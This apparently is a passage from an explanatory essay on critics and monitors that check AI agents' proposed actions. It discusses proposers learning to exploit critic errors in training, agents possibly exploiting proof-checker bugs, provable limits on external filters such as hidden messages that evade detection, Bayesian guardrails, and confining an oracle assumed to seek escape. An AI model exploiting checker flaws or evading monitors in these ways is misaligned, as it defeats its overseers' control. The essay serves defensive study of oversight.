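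Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained a model on a critic's verdicts about an agent's actions, and 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used models from the Qwen family. The size of the effect for a coding agent is therefore unknown.

An outside attacker deliberately looks for the critic's errors and may need only one. The critic's average miss rate on ordinary actions is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker, so developers have to test that separately.

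### What the defenses cost

A developer can check for exploitation by keeping one critic out of both training and the choice among proposals. If the working critic's approval rate rises during training and the held-out critic's does not, the proposer is probably exploiting errors. However, the developer can't use the held-out critic to improve the agent, even if it is a good critic. It also becomes less reliable as a check if the developer keeps whichever version of the agent scores best with it, because this selects for its errors too. The two critics may also have the same weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained against a judge that reasons before it answers also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge that the researchers used to measure true quality.

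A trusted check during training helps more, but it may have to be frequent. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker in one step out of ten, runs that would have stalled still did, but later. They had to use it in every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the flawed checker usually ended up accepting everything.

Several critics catch more bad actions than a single critic only if they fail on different actions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, were worth about two independent votes. Requiring every critic to approve reduces misses, but each added critic brings more false alarms and increases the running cost. A majority vote can accept more bad proposals than a single judge would. If a bad proposal has an 80% chance of fooling each of three independent judges, it wins a majority about 90% of the time. Iyengar found that a third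 of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight judges. More votes help only if they increase the acceptance of good answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of bad ones. Iyengar's judges failed this condition on the mathematics test but met it on a set of science questions.

Retry limits are simple to add and work without any knowledge of the critic's errors. If verdicts are independent and the critic misses 17% of dangerous actions, the limit of three refusals in a row that Claude Code and Codex use still leaves a 43% chance that a dangerous action passes. Stopping at the first refusal would lower this to 17%, but every false alarm would then end the task or interrupt the user. Limiting the number of candidates has a similar effect in best-of-*n* selection, but the system then never generates some good proposals.

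Retraining a critic on its known misses removes those misses and some similar ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, it reduced the average number of wrong approvals during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search then found other errors, which the retrained judges still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining also needs people to find and label the misses, and a miss used in training can no longer serve as a fair test.

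Exact rules are the only defense here that repetition and selection can't weaken. If a sound critic enforces a rule, it rejects every proposal that breaks the rule, however many times the agent tries. But a gap in the rule is a systematic error, and the critic will miss every bad proposal that falls within it. Exact rules also take work to write and block some legitimate actions. For example, if the agent may delete only branches the user has named, a user who wants to remove 40 old branches has to type 40 names. Exact rules therefore make the most sense for the few outcomes that nobody can undo.

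## Can a weaker critic constrain a stronger proposer?

A weak critic can constrain a strong proposer when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Even an exact critic can be a very simple program. For example, the plan validator VAL can't write plans, yet it caught every invalid plan from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more planning tasks than the best conventional planner. VAL only had to step through the plans Gemini proposed, the same division of work as in LLM-Modulo. Checking is much easier than finding for plans and proofs, but not for everything a language agent does.

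### Checking a plan and finding one

VAL checks a 30-step plan in 30 rounds, one for each step. If ten actions are available at every step, there are 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of that length, and the planner has to find one that reaches the goal.

Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete for tasks in the standard symbolic form. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class, because a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. Nobody has found a fast method for such problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

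This classification describes the worst case. Block-stacking is much easier, because an agent can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. That takes at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for the 477 blocks in Gemini's largest problems.

Checking can also be slow if the plan is very long, because VAL's work grows with the length of the plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three pegs, moving 20 disks from one peg to another takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles that number.

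If an agent reports that a task is impossible, VAL has no plan to check.

### A small checker for very hard proofs

The clearest case of a simple critic and a very capable proposer comes from mathematics. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

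Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It contains nothing about waves, and it applies the same rules whether a student or OpenAI's best model wrote the proof. A step that would persuade a mathematician still fails if it doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

Writing such proofs used to take people years. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

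Checking a proof is usually far quicker than producing one. Lean's main library has nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, and a new kernel can check all of it in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Very large proofs still need large machines. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a Lean blog post, describes how one attempt to compile the Fermat proof ran out of memory, and another succeeded on a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

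The kernel can constrain a stronger prover only if the kernel's code is correct. In July 2026, a bug let it accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. An older version of a second, independent checker had also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug.

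Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. This argument is a version of Anderson's old condition that a reference monitor must be small enough to analyze completely. Paulson also knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent try this without being told to. Breitner responded to the worry by supervising Claude while it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel is consistent, which rules out accepting a proof of a false statement. The official kernel checked that proof. The guarantee assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. A compiler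 bug could still undermine it, so the developers recommend also checking important proofs with a second version written in another programming language.

Here a stronger proposer helped build a better critic, and people could use it without having to trust Claude's judgment. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What people still have to check

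Lean establishes that a proof supports the formal statement. Whether that statement is the one people had in mind is a separate question. Xena gives this example:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof, so the error is discovered when nobody can prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean accepts its proof and the error can go unnoticed.

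Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of these groups. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

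A formal statement doesn't always match the informal one. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in early October, and four days later *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later counted about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

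In December, OpenAI's models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which goes beyond the theorem Lean checked.

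The written proof may also differ from the Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so none can guarantee a faithful translation. When the two proofs differ, the theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but the Lean check is not evidence for the written argument.

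Software has the same problem. An Anthropic engineer had Claude translate the company's toolkit for building agents into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the software. A faulty specification likewise leads an agent's monitor to approve the wrong actions.

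### Where checking is no longer easy

A proof is valid or invalid as written, but whether an action is harmful depends on what happens afterwards. In chess, for example, a short program can check whether a move is legal, but judging whether the move loses the game requires playing about as well as the player who made it.

Many of an agent's actions are like the second case. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that writes a complex plan for cutting a company's costs, which subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. The plan's arithmetic may be correct and its wording harmless, so a critic has to work out what would happen if the company followed it. This may take as much skill as writing the plan. The critic can't use a trial run to see how clients will react, though it can use one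 to see what a command does to files.

Harm can also build up over many steps that each look harmless. Suppose an agent writes three public reports about the same anonymous patient. The first mentions the patient's town, the second the date of birth and the third an unusual occupation. The three reports together may identify the patient, even though none does alone. A critic that reads one report at a time will approve all three.

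Giving the critic the full history helps, but it also makes the critic's job harder, because a run of 200 actions contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three that might be harmful in combination. An exact monitor such as Agent-C can enforce rules about earlier actions with little overhead, but someone has to anticipate each harmful combination.

Rules about intent raise a different problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "everything left over from the spring trial". The agent reads months of history and picks out six branches. It can prove that the branches exist and were last changed in April, but it can't prove that the user meant those six. A strong proposer may well understand the request better than a weak critic, and then the critic's refusal is a false alarm. But the critic can't simply defer to the proposer, which may also be wrong or have a persuasive excuse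 for going too far. If the user is asked to confirm the six names, the critic no longer has to infer intent and can check the deletion against the user's answer, which even a simple program can do.

### Measuring how well models check answers

Researchers call the difference between producing and checking answers the generation-verification gap, but they use the term in two opposite ways. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a language model answers each question *K* times and a verifier, such as a reward model or another language model, helps choose one answer. The gap is

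Pass@*K* − success rate

Pass@*K* is the share of questions for which at least one of the *K* answers is right, and the success rate is the share for which the system chooses a right answer. If these are 90% and 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. A large gap means the system often produces a right answer but chooses a wrong one.

The same calculation for the 15 models tested on Colombian law, with one answer from each, gives a gap of about 14 points for a majority vote and about 8 points for the best single model.

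*The Future of Facts* (2026) uses the term for the opposite situation, in which a model verifies better than it generates. Its experiments with invented facts found a robust advantage for verification, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. People have a similar advantage when they recognize a name they couldn't recall. The paper also cites an earlier test in which Qwen-2 showed no such advantage on factual questions, and research on other kinds of tasks in which models generated better than they verified.

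The advantage may also shrink with use. Many methods for improving a model with its own judgments assume that it checks better than it generates. *The Future of Facts* describes a theory that repeated self-improvement makes the two abilities converge. If so, a critic made from the same model would add less and less.

In the 2023 block-stacking experiments, a language model was a far worse critic than VAL. Language models have since become much better critics. Those that Khullar and colleagues tested almost always recognized working code when they judged it in a new conversation.

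However, a test in which the same model is both proposer and critic is weak evidence that a small critic can constrain a large proposer. A small model might spot a wrong date that it could easily have written itself, yet be unable to follow the larger model's reasoning.

### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball and colleagues argue that no filter outside a language model can make it safe in general. They consider filters that read a model's prompts and filters that read its outputs. Their main result is about prompt filters and assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model.

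It relies on time-lock puzzles, calculations that take a known number of steps and that nobody can speed up by adding computers. One such puzzle asks for

*r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*

which is the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, a solver has to square the number and take the remainder *t* times in a row. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's maker can instead divide the exponent, 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep the remainder, 4. The answer is then 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can find them from *n*.

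A model can solve some puzzles that a filter with much less computing time can't. Ball and colleagues use this to prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts and a language model for which no such filter can tell the two sources apart. Giving the filter more time doesn't help if the model and the person writing the prompts share a secret key.

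The result for outputs is closer to the situation of an agent's critic, and it doesn't require the filter to be weaker than the model. For any language model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model that runs about as fast, and a measure of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

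The proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions and show only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main result behave in a contrived way. The output result also uses an artificial measure of harm, which counts an output as harmful if it contains a hidden message that would take far too long to unlock. Most harms that worry users, such as a deleted database, leave much plainer signs. The theorems therefore give no estimate of how often a critic will fail with a model trained in the usual way.

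Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything.

They also conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so safety requires access to the model's internals. The theorems rule out a universal external filter, but they don't establish that looking inside a model would work. They also don't rule out some simple critics. For example, a critic that refuses every deletion doesn't have to recognize a hidden purpose, because it only checks whether the action is visibly a deletion.

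### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask what a critic could guarantee if it didn't know how the world works but could weigh all the plausible theories. They compare the critic to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could approve a dangerous action. If the committee follows its most worried member, it won't underestimate the danger, but it may refuse many actions.

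To soften this, the critic ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible. It ranks the theories by their probability given the evidence and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The critic's bound is the highest chance of harm under any remaining theory.

Suppose an agent wants to delete an old branch, and the critic has four theories about it. The numbers are invented.

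| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the branch | 60% | 1% |
| A colleague still works on it | 30% | 20% |
| An old release depends on it | 8% | 10% |
| An automatic job reads it | 2% | 30% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is 8%. With *α* = 0.1, the cautious critic keeps the first two theories, so its bound is 20%. If the developer has set a limit of 10%, a critic that uses the average approves the deletion and the cautious critic refuses it.

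The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound, for any action at any time. It holds if

*α* < *δ* × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the probability that the critic gave the correct theory before it had any evidence. If the four theories started out equally likely and the developer wants 95% confidence, *α* must be below 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. The critic then has to keep all four theories, and the bound rises to 30%.

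Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from the same source. After enough observations, the critic can use the single theory with the highest product of probability and chance of harm, which is the second theory in the table. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent.

They tested these critics in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence would require *α* below about 0.00005. With *α* close to zero, the critic refused almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With *α* close to 1, the critic rarely refused and explosions were common. At values in between, the cautious critic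 did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

As with probabilistic shields, limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the total risk low. The agent still died often under a critic that was given the true theory but allowed a 10% chance of harm per action, since 25 actions at that risk carry a total risk of about 93%.

The bound covers every action, however clever the proposer is, but it holds only if one of the critic's theories is correct and the critic can calculate the probabilities. In practice a neural network would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of its errors as an open problem. They also ask how developers could prevent the proposer from learning to exploit the estimates. Other open problems include limiting excessive caution and turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something the critic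 can calculate.

The critic also needs reliable records of past harm. Until the recording fails, the theory that an action causes harm fits the evidence as well as the theory that it leads someone to record harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and treating interference with the records as a harm in itself, so that the critic can try to prevent even the first case of interference.

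In 2025, Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for agents. Ball and colleagues object that their own result about outputs applies even if the guardrail is more powerful than the system it checks. They also note that the proposal accepts the need for a guardrail as intelligent as the system it oversees, and they ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all.

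One answer is that a system able to judge actions may still be slower or much worse at finding them. This again depends on checking being easier than finding. The two theoretical results are also compatible, because the Bayesian bound assumes that the critic can calculate its probabilities, while Ball and colleagues describe harms that no efficient calculation can detect. A cautious critic could avoid such harms only by refusing every action whose safety it couldn't determine.

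### Giving the proposer fewer options

If the critic can't become stronger, the developer can make the critic's job easier by restricting what the agent may propose. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an early version of this idea for a system that only answers questions. The paper assumes that the system would try to escape its confinement and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. The paper's "low-bandwidth Oracle" can choose only from a limited list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe, so even a very capable system can't write a persuasive message.

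For a language agent, the list would consist of tools with narrow, predictable effects. The branch task could use any of these:

| What the agent may do | What the critic has to judge | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Run any shell command | Everything the command might do | Nothing |
| Delete one branch by name | Whether the user wanted that branch deleted | Other repairs to the repository |
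| Delete a local branch whose changes are already in the main version | Two facts that a program can look up | Help with abandoned work that was never merged |
| Suggest a list of branches | Very little, since the user does the deleting | Most of the time saved |

In the third row, a few lines of code can constrain the most capable model available. The developer could also replace branch deletion with archiving for 30 days. Mistakes would then do less harm, so it would be acceptable for the critic to miss more of them.

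A developer can also let the agent propose anything but accept only actions that come with evidence the critic can check. The agent might have to name the change in the main version that contains the branch's work, and the critic would look it up. Lean works the same way, since the prover has to supply every step. But many useful actions, such as writing a tactful reply to a customer, have no evidence of this kind.

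These restrictions are less effective against harm that builds up over several steps. A developer can test each of 50 permitted actions separately, but those actions form 2,500 ordered pairs and nearly 10<sup>17</sup> sequences of ten. Developers can rule out dangerous combinations only if the list is short or its actions affect separate things.

The loss in usefulness can be large, as it was in Sankar and colleagues' tests for the agents that had no permission to change records. A more capable model may find better ways to use a short list of actions, but it can't complete a task that requires an action missing from the list.
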